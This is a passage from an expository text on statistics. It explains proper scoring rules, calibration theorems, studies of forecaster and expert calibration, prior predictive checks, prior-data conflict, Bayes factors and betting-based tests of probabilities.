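The algebra is the same as before, with the forecaster's credence c in place of the frequency. The announced probability p doesn't affect the second term, and the first term is smallest when p equals c. Someone who is 70% confident of rain expects a Brier penalty of 0.21 for saying 70%, 0.22 for saying 60% and 0.30 for saying 100%. Under a *proper scoring rule*, people expect their best score when they state what they believe. The Brier and logarithmic scores are both examples.

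Many natural rules are not proper. If the penalty were the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, rather than its square, the same person would expect a penalty of 0.42 for saying 70% and 0.30 for saying 100%, so the rule would reward exaggeration.

Even under a proper scoring rule, a prize can encourage people to exaggerate. MacKay's mathematics department at the University of York runs tournaments in which people state probabilities for football matches. If only the winner gets a prize, players slightly behind near the end do best by announcing more extreme probabilities than they believe and hoping for luck. In 2010, MacKay was leading with a few games to go, so he announced more cautious probabilities than he had calculated. He recommends paying people in proportion to their scores and collecting all forecasts in advance.

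A proper scoring rule guarantees only that forecasters expect their best score from reporting the probability they actually believe. A gardener whose wish for rain has led her to believe that rain is 70% likely will honestly report 70%, and only comparing her forecasts with the weather can show that the number was too high.

### Judging habits by their results

Ramsey had the basic idea long before Brier's score. In *Truth and Probability* (1926), he separated the logic of consistency, which includes the probability axioms, from a logic of truth, which asks whether beliefs fit the facts. His example of the yellow toadstools belongs to the logic of truth. A single opinion can only be true or false, but a habit of forming opinions can be judged by how often it leads to truth. Ramsey therefore praised or blamed particular opinions according to the habits that produced them. He applied the same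 test to memory, where the best degree of trust in a certain feeling of remembering something depends on how often the remembered event really happened.

This gave Ramsey a way to avoid the problem of the priors. He accepted that one could work backwards from a person's present credences to those they must have held before making any observations. He expected natural selection to have produced these initial credences, which would generally favour simpler possibilities, but he thought it meaningless to ask whether they were logically justified. He did think habits could be assessed, including induction, the habit of expecting unobserved cases to resemble observed ones. People can test induction only by induction, just as they can test memory only by relying on memory, but Ramsey did not think this circle was vicious.

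In notes from 1928, Ramsey listed some difficulties in defining "reasonable". A person may have learned a habit from experience that happened to be misleading. One then has to judge the wider habit of forming such habits. Some situations, such as a particular combination in a rarely played card game, are too uncommon for the actual proportion to mean much. Ramsey decided there was no point in fixing a precise sense of the word.

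In *Calibration*, van Fraassen (1983) turned a similar idea into a theorem. He distinguished whether a judgement is reasonable, which people should be able to tell when they make it, from whether later events vindicate it. A decision to see a play can be reasonable because the reviews were good, even if the performance is dreadful. He took vindication for probabilities to be calibration, and called a set of credences unreasonable if it could not possibly be calibrated.

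Someone who is 75% confident of rain and 30% confident of no rain fails this test. Among the days this person regards as alike, the frequencies of rain and no rain must add up to 100%, so at least one of the two credences is wrong by 2.5 percentage points or more. Van Fraassen proved that credences can come as close as one likes to calibration in some possible course of events if and only if they obey the probability axioms. Requiring that calibration be possible therefore rules out exactly the same credences as the Dutch book argument does. The cheese believer still passes, and ruling out more credences requires comparing them with actual outcomes.

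Van Fraassen also showed why the grouping of forecasts matters. Suppose that on each of 100 days a forecaster gives 30% to rain, 50% to rain or snow, and 30% to rain, snow or hail. It never rains, it snows on 50 days, and it hails on 10 others. Of the 200 forecasts of 30%, 60 came true, which is 30%. Half of the 50% forecasts came true. The forecaster looks perfectly calibrated, but gave a lower probability to "rain, snow or hail" than to "rain or snow", which is incoherent. The calibration record shows the fault only if each kind of question is tallied separately.

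### Dawid's theorem

In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, Dawid (1982) considers a coherent forecaster who learns each day's weather before making the next forecast. Someone then picks a group of days to check, such as all the days on which the forecast was about 30%, or all the days that followed a rainy one. Any group is allowed as long as the decision to include a day doesn't depend on that day's weather. Dawid proved that if the group grows without limit, the forecaster must be certain that the frequency of rain on those days and the average forecast for them will converge.

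By the forecaster's own probabilities, given everything known on a particular evening, the expected difference between tomorrow's outcome (1 or 0) and the forecast for tomorrow is zero. The sum of these differences therefore behaves like a gambler's winnings in a long series of small, fair bets, and the forecaster should expect the average difference to tend to zero over many days.

Suppose the forecaster examines years of records and finds that it rained on only 20% of the days given a 30% forecast. Dawid argues that it would be incoherent to correct for this by saying 20% whenever 30% seems right. The forecaster already knew the record when arriving at 30% for tomorrow, so they would be giving two different probabilities to the same event on the same information.

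His other example concerns temperature. Each evening the forecaster names a temperature that they consider tomorrow's maximum equally likely to be above or below. By the forecaster's own credences, the results are like tosses of a fair coin, so the probability that 80 of the next 100 days will be above is less than one in a billion. Even if that happens, a coherent forecaster must give 50% to "above" for the following day, and so must dismiss the possibility of miscalibration however strong the evidence for it.

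Dawid found this hard to accept. Miscalibration is common and no realistic forecaster is certain of avoiding it, so it should not have a probability of zero. He concluded that people should treat their own credences as tentatively as they would a statistical program, and change or replace them if the predictions go wrong. He admitted that this process is incoherent, that he could see no clear principles for doing it, and that nothing guaranteed it would work better than staying coherent.

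The statistician Joseph Kadane replied that coherence was never meant to ensure that beliefs match events. Someone who is certain that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and no even-numbered day is coherent but will soon be badly wrong. The forecaster in the theorem has also decided in advance how to respond to every possible observation, including future data and future theories of the weather, which no person could do. Kadane thought it reasonable for such a forecaster to expect to learn everything that can be learned in an infinitely long run, and pointed out that no finite record can contradict a claim about that run.

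This reply works better for the ideal forecaster than for real ones, who have never worked out how they would respond to every possible record. If events they give a 30% chance keep happening 20% of the time, they probably evaluated the chances carelessly, and de Finetti allowed people to revise careless evaluations. The theorem is a bigger problem for anyone who thinks coherence is the only standard, because a forecaster whose only standard is coherence could never have a reason to make such a revision.

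The theorem depends on feedback. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, report that people who don't learn the outcomes should expect to be calibrated on an exchangeable set of events only if they regard the events as independent. For example, suppose an onlooker to the six-box game has to forecast 100 draws from the chosen box without seeing the results. The onlooker should give white a probability of 50% every time, but no box is half white, so the share of white draws will probably be well away from 50%. The onlooker is coherent and has used all the available information, yet expects to be miscalibrated. Kadane and Lichtenstein concluded that efforts to train people to be calibrated may be misplaced.

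### Calibration without knowledge of the weather

A forecaster who follows a fixed rule cannot be sure of becoming calibrated, because every such rule fails in some possible climate (Oakes 1985). In the simplest example, it rains whenever the forecast is below 50% and stays dry otherwise, so it always rains after a forecast of 40% and never after a forecast of 60%.

Foster and Vohra (1998) proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* that a forecaster who randomizes can bring stated probabilities and actual frequencies as close together as they like, whatever the sequence of events. Foster and Hart later found a simple procedure for yes-or-no events. The forecaster uses only round numbers, such as 0%, 10% and 20%, and keeps a tally for each. Suppose it rained on 10 of the 20 days when they said 40%, two more than that forecast implies, and on six of the 20 days when they said 50%, four fewer than that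 forecast implies. For tomorrow, they pick between these two forecasts at random, with a 2/3 chance of 40% and a 1/3 chance of 50%.

If it rains, saying 50% would reduce the error in the tally for 50%, while saying 40% would increase the error in the tally for 40%. If it stays dry, the effects are reversed. The chances of saying each number are in inverse proportion to the errors of two days and four days, so the good and bad effects nearly cancel on average, whatever the weather. Over a long time, the errors become small compared with the number of days. If one of the tallies is exactly right, the forecaster uses that number.

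The procedure requires no information about the weather and works equally well for a list of unrelated events. Foster and Hart call it "backcasting" because it repairs the calibration of past forecasts and predicts nothing. They suggest that calibration is easier to achieve than it looks, which makes good records less surprising. For example, the website FiveThirtyEight, which forecast elections and sports, gave a 10% chance to 107,962 things, of which 9% happened. Foster and Hart don't suggest that the website used their procedure on purpose.

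Calibration alone therefore cannot identify an expert, as *Calibeating Made Simple* (2026) also concludes. Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, recommend testing experts by the Brier score, because it measures both calibration and how well forecasts separate one kind of day from another. The randomizing forecaster is not guaranteed to separate them any better than the almanac reader does.

The same paper answers one of Dawid's worries. Any forecaster's record can be corrected by replacing each forecast with the frequency of rain on the earlier days when that forecaster gave the same forecast. Foster and Hart prove that, over a long enough period, this lowers the Brier score by at least the forecaster's miscalibration, however the weather behaves. The guarantee holds even though the correction may be incoherent in Dawid's sense. Unlike the randomizing procedure, the correction keeps whatever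 knowledge the forecaster used to sort the days.

### How well calibrated people are

In an early study, Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa asked business students at Harvard for ranges that they were 98% sure contained the answers to factual questions. Only about 2% of the answers should have been outside the ranges, but about 40% were. The rate fell after the students saw their results but was still many times too high. One limitation of such questions is that people may never have had to give a 98% range for an obscure quantity before.

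Researchers have since found overconfidence in many professions. Kelly and Mandel (2024), in *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, review studies that found it in company executives predicting the stock market, doctors making diagnoses and cancer specialists forecasting the results of clinical trials. Weather forecasters, racetrack bettors and experienced bridge players, who all find out quickly whether they were right, are well calibrated.

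An American study from 1975 found that intelligence analysts were slightly but consistently overconfident in their forecasts of military events. More recent analyses of over 2,000 forecasts found that analysts were underconfident, giving more cautious probabilities than the outcomes warranted. They were most underconfident when they were most likely to have to answer for their mistakes.

Studies of whether feedback improves calibration also conflict. Several found that people became better calibrated when they saw how their stated probabilities compared with their actual success rates, but at least two found no such effect. Telling people only the right answers improved calibration in some experiments, shifted people from overconfidence to underconfidence in another, and worsened overconfidence in one by encouraging hindsight bias, the feeling of having known the answer all along.

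Kelly and Mandel tested a three-to-four-hour commercial online course on 70 Canadian intelligence analysts. Before and after the course, each analyst answered 20 true-or-false questions about which of two cities had more people, stating their confidence from 50% to 100%. They also gave 20 ranges that they were 90% sure contained a city's population. One of the course's exercises, a practical use of D'Agostini's virtual bet, asks people whether they would rather win a prize if the answer is in their range or with a known chance of 90%. People who prefer the known chance should widen their range.

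The analysts' ranges were too narrow before the course and better calibrated after it. But on the true-or-false questions, they were underconfident at the start and became more so. Analysts who improved on one task were no more likely to improve on the other. Kelly and Mandel concluded that the course had made the analysts less confident in general, without making them better at judging how much they knew. An improved calibration score can therefore be misleading, since lowering everyone's confidence will improve the score of any group that starts out overconfident. The study had no untrained group for comparison.

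Other studies are more encouraging, though the effects are small. In *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app*, Gruetzemacher, Lee and Paradice had 153 business students make 52 forecasts about American college football over 11 weeks. The harder version of their training, which took under half an hour, modestly reduced overconfidence and improved calibration and accuracy. In forecasting tournaments that the US intelligence community sponsored from 2011, researchers led by Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers gave some volunteers less than an hour of training. Over four years, the trained forecasters' Brier scores were 6% to 11% better than those of a control group. These scores are better evidence of useful skill than quiz results are, because they came from forecasts of real political events.

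Tournaments also have to separate skill from luck, which takes many questions. MacKay compares someone who knows that the true chance of each event is 50% with someone who always says 60%. The first gets a penalty of 0.25 every time. The second gets 0.16 if the event happens and 0.36 if it doesn't, an average of 0.26. Over 100 questions, the second forecaster wins if more than 55 of the events happen, a chance of roughly 16%. Over 400 questions, the chance is still about 2%.

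The York tournament for the 2010 World Cup had only 64 matches, and MacKay won by 0.002 over somebody who had copied the bookmakers' odds. By his rule of thumb, the margin would have to be about 0.02 for us to be almost certain that the winner was the best forecaster, and he concludes that he probably got lucky. Luck matters more when there are many contestants. *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (Aldous, 2019) found in simulations that the winner of such a tournament is less likely than intuition suggests to be one of the few best forecasters. A more accurate forecaster usually beats a less accurate one in a direct comparison, but among many mediocre contestants, a few are likely to have a lucky run.

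Engineers and risk analysts often need probabilities for events that have hardly ever happened, such as the failure of a particular kind of dam, and have to rely on expert opinion. Roger Cooke, a mathematician, developed a method for deciding which experts to listen to. Besides the questions of interest, each expert answers test questions from the same field whose answers the analyst knows or soon will. For every quantity, the expert gives three values that, in the expert's judgment, the truth has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. On 20 test questions, a calibrated expert should expect one true answer below the lowest value, nine in each of the two middle ranges and one above the highest.

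A statistical test measures how easily chance could explain an expert's departure from this pattern. An expert whose answers fall 6, 4, 4 and 6 instead of the expected 1, 9, 9 and 1 gets a calibration score of about one in a million. Cooke multiplies this by an informativeness score, which is higher for narrower ranges, and gives no weight to experts whose calibration is below a threshold. The combined opinion is the average of the remaining experts' opinions, weighted by the product of their two scores.

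Researchers disagree about how much weighting experts by their performance on test questions improves on a simple average of everyone's opinions. The weighted opinion has usually done better on the test questions, but partly because those questions determined the weights. Robert Clemen tested the method in 2008 on questions left out of the weighting and found no reliable advantage. Abigail Colson and Cooke later tested it on a larger set of studies and found that the weighted opinion usually still did better. The method also assumes that experts who do well on the test questions will do well on the others, which nobody can check when the other questions have no answers yet.

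### What a record shows about one question

Records of past forecasts would help the stranger in the valley tell the farmer from the sincere neighbour who learns nothing from looking at the sky. Suppose each has forecast a 70% chance of rain on 100 past evenings, and rain followed 72 of the farmer's forecasts and 31 of the neighbour's. The stranger then has a good reason to use the farmer's 70% for tomorrow, and to treat the neighbour's 70% as about 30%, the base rate.

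Suppose it rains on 30% of days, and a forecaster draws each day's probability of rain from a hat. If the slips carry different numbers, the miscalibration is easy to detect, because it will rain on about 30% of days whichever number is drawn. But if every slip reads 30%, the forecaster is perfectly calibrated and earns the same Brier score as someone who looked up the rate in an almanac. Their forecasts are identical, so no score can distinguish them.

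A forecaster's record is evidence about a single forecast only if the other forecasts are relevantly similar to it, so using the record requires deciding which ones are. Van Fraassen imagines someone who gives 1/6 to rain today and then 1/6 to a one on each of 1,000 throws of a fair die. This person will probably be almost perfectly calibrated over the 1,001 forecasts, but we can't use the record to judge whether 1/6 was reasonable for rain. A stranger who trusts the farmer about tomorrow is treating tomorrow's forecast as exchangeable with the farmer's past ones, and would be unwise to extend this trust to the farmer's opinion of an election.

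*The calibration question* (1984) argues that long-run frequencies are irrelevant to evaluating the probability of any event, and that calibration is a property of someone's whole body of opinion. But a person choosing between two forecasters needs some reason to prefer one, and their past success on similar questions is evidence of how much each of them knows. This is so even though no frequency can contradict a forecast of 70% for tomorrow alone. Beddor, in *The Reliabilist and the Bayesian*, goes further and argues that reliability is what justifies a prior.

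A person can also have a good calibration record and hold an absurd belief. Suppose someone is 99% sure of each of 100 claims, of which 99 are ordinary facts about geography and history and one is that the Moon is made of cheese. Since 99 of the claims are true, this person is perfectly calibrated. The Brier score is more sensitive to the mistake, at 0.0099 for this person compared with 0.0001 if they had given the cheese claim 1%. But the cheese claim can be scored only because we already know what the Moon is made of. Before anyone had examined a Moon rock, this person would have been scored on the other 99 claims alone, and their record would have been excellent.

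Ramsey's advice to look for a wider habit helps here. People are presumably right less than 99% of the time when they are 99% sure of something that nearly all specialists reject. That is a reason to discount the belief that the Moon is made of cheese, even though there are no other Moons to count. The result depends on which habit we choose, though, and the believer might prefer to count every occasion on which they felt 99% sure.

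Track records are least useful for judging very small probabilities. Suppose one analyst gives 1% to each of 100 possible disasters, another gives 0.1% to each, and the disasters are independent. The chance that none of them happens is 37% under the first analyst's probabilities and 90% under the second's. If none happens, the likelihood ratio is only about 2.5 in favour of the second analyst, although their probabilities differ by a factor of ten. Someone who started with equal confidence in the two would become about 71% confident in the second.

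## Testing a prior by its predictions and by real bets

It takes many forecasts to build up a forecaster's record, but a single experiment can raise doubts about a prior. A prior implies a probability for every possible result, and the actual result may be one it made nearly impossible. Statisticians disagree about whether such a result counts against a subjective prior. Bets offer one way to approach the question, since two people with different priors will often be willing to bet against each other on what the data will be.

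### What a prior predicts

To work out which data to expect, a person needs a *model* as well as a prior. The model gives the probability of each possible set of data under each hypothesis. Weighting these probabilities by the prior and adding them up gives the *prior predictive distribution*:

P(data) = the sum, over all hypotheses, of P(data | hypothesis) × P(hypothesis).

The onlooker in the six-box game did this for a single draw and got 50% for white. The four people in the seed trial can do it for the first ten seeds:

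| Person | Probability that exactly 3 of 10 sprout | Probability that 3 or fewer sprout |
|---|---|---|
| Beginner (1, 1) | 9.1% | 36% |
| Neighbour (2, 18) | 6.9% | 96% |
| Merchant (30, 10) | 0.7% | 0.8% |
| Breeder, certain of 75% | 0.3% | 0.4% |

Three seeds sprouted, so the merchant and the breeder both saw a result that they had considered very unlikely.

A prior can also look wrong before there are any data. Suppose an ecologist wants to estimate what share of a bird species survives each year. Ecologists often work with the natural logarithm of the odds of survival, because it can take any value. To assume as little as possible, the ecologist gives this logarithm a bell-shaped prior centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 25. The logarithm is 4.6 at a survival rate of 99% and −4.6 at a rate of 1%. The prior therefore gives a probability of about 85% that either more than 99% of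 the birds survive each year or fewer than 1% do, which the ecologist did not mean to assume.

Newman, Villa and King (2025), in *Logistic regression models*, recommend choosing a sensible prior for the survival rate and working backwards to the priors on the model's coefficients. A prior with a standard deviation of about 1.8 makes all survival rates roughly equally probable. If the model also includes factors such as rainfall and food supply, each needs a narrower prior because their effects add up. Gelman, Vehtari and colleagues (2020), in *Bayesian workflow*, show this by simulation. They gave every factor's effect a prior with a standard deviation of 1 and generated 1,000 sets of 100 yes-or-no outcomes. With two factors, the share of "yes" outcomes varied widely between sets, but with 15 it was usually close to 0% or 100%.

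Statisticians call this kind of simulation a *prior predictive check*. Gabry, Simpson and colleagues (2017), in *Visualization in Bayesian workflow*, suggest that a cautious prior should leave some probability for extreme but plausible data and none for data that could not occur. Judging this takes knowledge of the subject but not the data, so *Applying Bayesian Analysis Guidelines to Empirical Software Engineering Data* (2021) concludes that the check isn't cheating. A strict subjectivist can agree, because the simulation, like D'Agostini's virtual bet, shows people that they don't believe something their prior implies, and they can correct the prior before they learn anything new.

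### Conflict between the prior and the data

Once the data arrive, a statistician can check how surprising they are under the prior. Evans and Moshonov proposed in 2006 to compare only the part of the data that bears on the unknown quantity with its prior predictive distribution, as *Checking for prior-data conflict using prior to posterior divergences* (2016) explains. In the seed trial, this part is the number of seeds that sprouted. The merchant's prior gave a probability of 0.8% to three or fewer sprouting, which is a sign of *prior-data conflict*. The order in which the seeds sprouted gives no information about the proportion, but it can be used to check the model. If the first three seeds in the row sprouted and no others did, the judgement that order doesn't matter may have been wrong.

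A low probability for the actual result is not enough to show that it conflicts with the prior, because every exact result of a long trial is improbable. The beginner gave a probability of only 1 in 1,001 to exactly 300 of 1,000 seeds sprouting, but gave the same probability to every other count. The check therefore uses the total probability the person gave to results at least as surprising as the actual one.

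A conflict between the prior and the data doesn't always affect the conclusion. The merchant's prior gave the low result from 1,000 seeds a few chances in a billion, yet the merchant's prediction for the next seed was within two percentage points of the observed frequency. But *The Measurement of Statistical Evidence as the Basis for Statistical Reasoning* (2019) reports that conclusions can be very sensitive to small changes in a prior that conflicts with the data. It suggests replacing such a prior with a less informative one, taken from a series constructed without using the data. Simply widening the prior until the conflict disappears is a poor remedy, according to *On one-sample Bayesian tests for the mean* (2019), because it biases the analysis. For example, an analyst testing whether a drug has any effect could spread the prior for the size of the effect so widely that any realistic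 result would favour the hypothesis of no effect.

*Sensitivity analysis* measures how much the conclusion depends on the prior by changing the prior and repeating the calculation. Kallioinen, Paananen and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting and diagnosing prior and likelihood sensitivity with power-scaling*, do this by raising the prior to a power. A power of 2 roughly doubles the weight of the prior compared with the data, and a power of 1/2 roughly halves it. For the merchant, the predictions for the next seed become:

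| Merchant's prior | Before the trial | After 3 of 10 sprout | After 300 of 1,000 sprout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power 1/2: (15.5, 5.5) | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.309 |
| Original: (30, 10) | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.317 |
| Power 2: (59, 19) | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.333 |

After ten seeds, the answer depends noticeably on how strongly the merchant held the prior, but after a thousand it hardly does. The method wouldn't reveal any sensitivity to the breeder's prior, because zero raised to any positive power is still zero. Kallioinen and colleagues caution that finding no sensitivity to this change does not prove that a model is sound, and they advise against repeatedly adjusting a prior until the warnings stop.

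The FDA, the US drug regulator, tells companies to choose and justify a prior before the trial and to explain how it influences the results, according to *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drugs and Biologics* (2026), a summary of its draft guidance. Becaris Publishing reports that the draft also recommends checking whether the prior conflicts with the data and trying alternative priors. The worry is that a company will choose an optimistic prior to get its drug approved. Gelman, van Zwet and Więcek, in *FDA Draft Guidance for the Use of Bayesian Methods in Clinical Trials*, want companies to state the prior clearly and let readers judge its influence. They add that people should scrutinize the prior and the model when the data arrive, and may need to revise either.

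### Can data refute a subjective prior?

This last recommendation is controversial. *Beyond subjective and objective in statistics* (Gelman and Hennig, 2015) argues that a strictly subjective prior cannot be falsified. A subjective Bayesian fixes the prior before seeing the data and can then update it only through Bayes' rule, so discarding the prior because it fits the data badly would violate coherence. The paper's example is a person who is certain that a series of 0s and 1s is exchangeable, meaning that the order doesn't matter, and who then sees twenty 0s, twenty 1s and ten more 0s. Anyone else would conclude that the order matters, but this person can never change their mind.

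Gelman and Hennig still support using priors. They describe a "falsificationist" Bayesianism in which analysts treat the prior and the model as assumptions, test them, and replace those that fail. They concede that a test of the prior may be weak. If the prior describes a population of possible drug effects, for example, an experiment on one drug gives information about only one member of that population.

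Gelman and Yao (2020), in *Holes in Bayesian Statistics*, object to the idea that nobody can refute a prior because it represents a person's beliefs by definition. They argue that if people could write down an unassailable opinion before seeing the data, they could also look at the data and write down an unassailable posterior. Bayesian methods are useful because people can't reliably write down a posterior directly, and their priors are unlikely to be any more reliable.

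Gelman and Yao give the common example of a researcher whose estimate of a treatment's effect is one standard error above zero, which most people would consider weak evidence. With a flat prior, which treats all possible effects as equally probable, the posterior probability that the effect is positive is 84%, so the researcher should be willing to bet on it at 5 to 1. Gelman and Yao think anyone who did this regularly would go broke, because real effects are usually no bigger than the standard error. If real effects follow a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of one standard error, the right probability is about 76%, and someone who keeps risking $5 to win $1 will lose an average of 44 cents per bet.

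A defender of subjective priors could answer that hardly anyone believes a flat prior. Gelman has made a similar point with the example of a person who steps on an accurate scale after giving their own weight a prior centred on zero with a standard deviation of 10,000 kg. This prior works well enough because the scale reading almost entirely determines the result, but it is an assumption made for convenience, and nobody would bet on it. The flat prior therefore doesn't show that people's real beliefs fail such tests, although it does show that calling a prior "subjective" doesn't make it somebody's belief.

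In *How to Evaluate a Subjective Prior Objectively* (Bayesian Spectacles), a reply to Gelman and Hennig, the psychologists Quentin Gronau and Eric-Jan Wagenmakers argue that data can test a subjective prior if there is another prior to compare it with. Each prior gives the observed data a probability, and the ratio of these probabilities, the *Bayes factor*, shows which prior predicted the data better. The Bayes factor is a likelihood ratio in which the hypotheses being compared are whole priors.

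Gronau and Wagenmakers use an experiment by nine-year-old Emily Rosa on practitioners of "therapeutic touch", who claim to feel a human energy field. Fifteen practitioners put their hands through a screen and guessed which one Rosa was holding her own hand over. They were right 70 times out of 150, slightly less often than by chance. Gronau and Wagenmakers compare a sceptic, who is certain that the success rate is 50%, with a conservative believer, who expects a rate a little above 50%, an optimistic believer, who expects about 75%, and a visitor from Mars, who considers all rates equally probable. The sceptic predicted the data about 5 times better than the conservative believer, 7 times better than the Martian and 26 times better than the optimist. The conservative believer therefore predicted the data about 5 times better than the optimist, so someone who had been undecided between those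 two would now give the conservative a probability of 84%.

The same method works on the series of 0s and 1s. Suppose one person starts with the beginner's prior and is certain that the order doesn't matter, while a second expects each digit to match the previous one 90% of the time. The second person gives the observed series a probability about 85 billion times higher than the first does. An onlooker who started with a one-in-a-million prior on the second person's view would now favour it by about 85,000 to 1.

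But the first person gave that view zero credence, and zero times 85 billion is still zero. Others can see that the first person predicted badly, and the first person can't dispute the arithmetic, but coherent updating will never lead that person to accept the other view. A cautious subjectivist can avoid this by reserving a little credence for rival views in advance, though Gelman and Hennig doubt that anyone can do so for every possibility that might later matter.

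The comparison can show only that one prior did better than another, and both may be bad. The statistician Christian Robert has pointed out that it can also favour one prior only up to a point. If 30% of seeds keep sprouting, the beginner's advantage over the neighbour will level off at about 4 to 1, because learning from the same data will soon lead both to nearly the same predictions. Robert also objects to using data to choose a prior and then using the same data again with that prior. Gronau and Wagenmakers agree that this would be wrong and say they want only to find out which prior predicted best.

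Gelman and Yao don't trust Bayes factors for choosing between models, because widening a vague prior from a standard deviation of 10 to one of 1,000 can change the factor about 100-fold while barely affecting the estimates. This is a serious problem if the analyst chose the width for convenience. If the width represents what someone expected, the penalty for a wider prior is fair, because a person who spreads their credence over a range a hundred times as wide has predicted the actual result less well.

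### Rival priors as rival bettors

The Bayes factor also equals the number of dollars a gambler would have after starting with $1 and betting as follows. Suppose the gambler believes that a coin lands heads 70% of the time, and a bookmaker believes it is fair. The bookmaker sells two kinds of tickets for 50 cents each, one that pays $1 on heads and one that pays $1 on tails. Before each toss, the gambler spends 70% of their money on heads tickets and 30% on tails tickets. Heads multiplies the gambler's money by 0.7/0.5 = 1.4, and tails multiplies it by 0.3/0.5 = 0.6.

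After 7 heads in 10 tosses, the dollar has become 1.4⁷ × 0.6³, or about $2.28. After 70 heads in 100, it has become about $3,700. These amounts equal the likelihood ratios between the gambler's view and the bookmaker's. The probability of 7 heads and 3 tails in a particular order is 0.7⁷ × 0.3³ for the gambler and 0.5¹⁰ for the bookmaker, and the first divided by the second is about 2.28. A person who gives the two views equal odds at the start should therefore be 70% confident in the gambler's view after ten tosses and 99.97% confident after a hundred.

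Other gamblers could bet against the same bookmaker, each dividing their money according to their own credences:

| Gambler's credence in heads | $1 after 7 heads in 10 | $1 after 70 heads in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Always 70% | $2.28 | about $3,700 |
| Always 90% | $0.49 | less than a tenth of a cent |
| Beginner's prior (1, 1), updated after each toss | $0.78 | about $430 |

The gambler who always gives heads a 90% chance is right that the coin favours heads but loses almost everything through overconfidence. The beginner loses money at first while learning about the coin, then does well, but ends up with only about a ninth as much as the first gambler, who knew the right answer from the start.

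### Testing by betting

Shafer (2019), in *The Language of Betting as a Strategy for Statistical and Scientific Communication*, turns betting into a general way of testing probabilities. When someone claims that certain probabilities describe a phenomenon, a challenger who hasn't seen the outcome may choose any payoff that can't be negative and buy it at its expected value under those probabilities. The *betting score* is the factor by which the bet multiplies the challenger's money. Shafer thinks a score of 5 might merit attention and a score of 100 or 1,000 might be conclusive.

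A stranger in the valley who doubts the neighbour's repeated 70% forecast of rain can bet against it as if the chance were 30%. Each evening, the stranger spends 30% of their money on tickets that cost 70 cents and pay $1 if it rains, and the other 70% on tickets that cost 30 cents and pay $1 if it stays dry. If it rains on three of the first ten days, the stranger's $1 becomes about $30. The same strategy against the farmer, with rain on seven days out of ten, would leave the stranger with about three cents.

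The stranger may change strategy every evening, or skip an evening, without spoiling the test. If the forecaster's probabilities are right, a person who buys only at the forecaster's prices will on average end up with what they started with, whatever their strategy. The chance of turning $1 into $20 or more is therefore at most 1 in 20. It could still happen, and Shafer likes that everybody knows a winning bettor may have been lucky.

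Every bet implies a rival set of probabilities, even if the bettor didn't have one in mind. Multiplying the payoff for each outcome by the forecaster's probability for that outcome gives the bettor's implied probabilities. The betting score is the likelihood ratio between these and the forecaster's probabilities. Suppose a theory predicts that a measurement will follow a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 10, and the measurement turns out to be 30. A bettor whose rival theory centred the same curve on 1 would have multiplied their money by only 1.34, even though a result that high had only about a 1 in 740 chance under the original theory and seems to refute it. The score is low because the rival theory made the result almost as surprising.

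If the challenger loses the bet, that doesn't establish that the forecaster is right, because the challenger may have bet on the wrong alternative. Someone who bet everything on rain every evening would go broke on the first dry day, no matter how bad the forecaster was. Greenland (2021), in *There are natural scores*, asks for real examples in which the goals of a study justify choosing one betting score among the endless possible ones, and in which the assumptions behind the model are themselves uncertain. Choosing the bet takes judgement, much as choosing a prior does.

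### The logarithmic score and Kelly's growth rate

Multiplying the betting factors together is the same as adding their logarithms. The logarithm of the gambler's money after any number of tosses is therefore

(sum of the logarithms of the gambler's probabilities for what happened) − (the same sum for the bookmaker).

Each sum is a forecaster's total logarithmic score, so a bet of this kind and a comparison of logarithmic scores are the same test.

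The engineer John Kelly showed in 1956 why a gambler might want to divide their money in this way. A gambler who wants the highest average winnings should put everything on heads each time, since each toss multiplies their expected money by 1.4. But one tail would ruin them, and the chance of ten heads in a row is only about 3%. Over many bets, money grows fastest if the gambler maximizes the expected logarithm of their money, and dividing it according to their credences does this. The gambler with the correct 70% credence has an expected growth rate of

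0.7 × ln(1.4) + 0.3 × ln(0.6) = 0.082 per toss,

or about 8.6% compounded. Any other division would grow more slowly. By their own lights, then, gamblers who want long-run growth have no reason to bet on anything other than what they believe.

### What real stakes add and where they fail

Shafer thinks play money is enough, because the aim is to make a point. With real money, a person who says 99% to sound confident, or 70% because they want rain, has to decide whether to risk money on that number. In a discussion on Gelman's blog, the astronomer Bill Jefferys gave an example in which a bet could reward a well-founded prior. A baseball player has 15 hits in his first 45 at-bats, an average of .333. Jefferys knows that major league averages are usually about .245, give or take .04, which suggests that the player will finish the season at around .270. He would happily bet on his figure against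 somebody who predicts .333.

Betting real money doesn't always improve forecasts. In 2004, Emile Servan-Schreiber and colleagues compared two online markets that predicted American football games, one using real money and the other play money, and found them about equally accurate. Players in the play-money market could win prizes and build a reputation, so the study suggests that incentives don't have to be cash, not that they are useless. The size of the stakes matters too, as Ramsey and Gillies noted.

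Some bets also have no taker, partly because an offer to take the other side is evidence about the event, as Gelman and Yao point out. In a *thin* market, where few people trade, the price may reflect only one or two people's opinions, and someone who thinks it is wrong may be unable to bet much before their own trades change it.

Other bets take too long to settle. Suppose a ticket pays $100 in 50 years. At an interest rate of 5%, even someone certain of winning should pay only about $8.70 for it today, because that sum would grow to $100 in a bank. Most people would rather do something else with the money. Nobody can settle a bet on what caused an event that left no evidence. Bets against very unlikely events also tie up money for little return. If a market prices a disaster at 1% when its real chance is 0.1%, people who know better must put up 99 cents for an expected profit of less than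 one cent, which fees can easily exceed.

Bettors may also have motives other than winning. Farmers may bet on drought as insurance, and football fans may back their team out of loyalty. David Rothschild and Rajiv Sethi studied trading on the website Intrade in the two weeks before the 2012 US presidential election and found that one trader had lost nearly $4 million backing Mitt Romney. The trader may have believed in Romney's chances, but may also have been hedging other investments or trying to make the campaign look healthier, and we can't determine which from the bets alone.

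### Do markets take money from people with bad beliefs?

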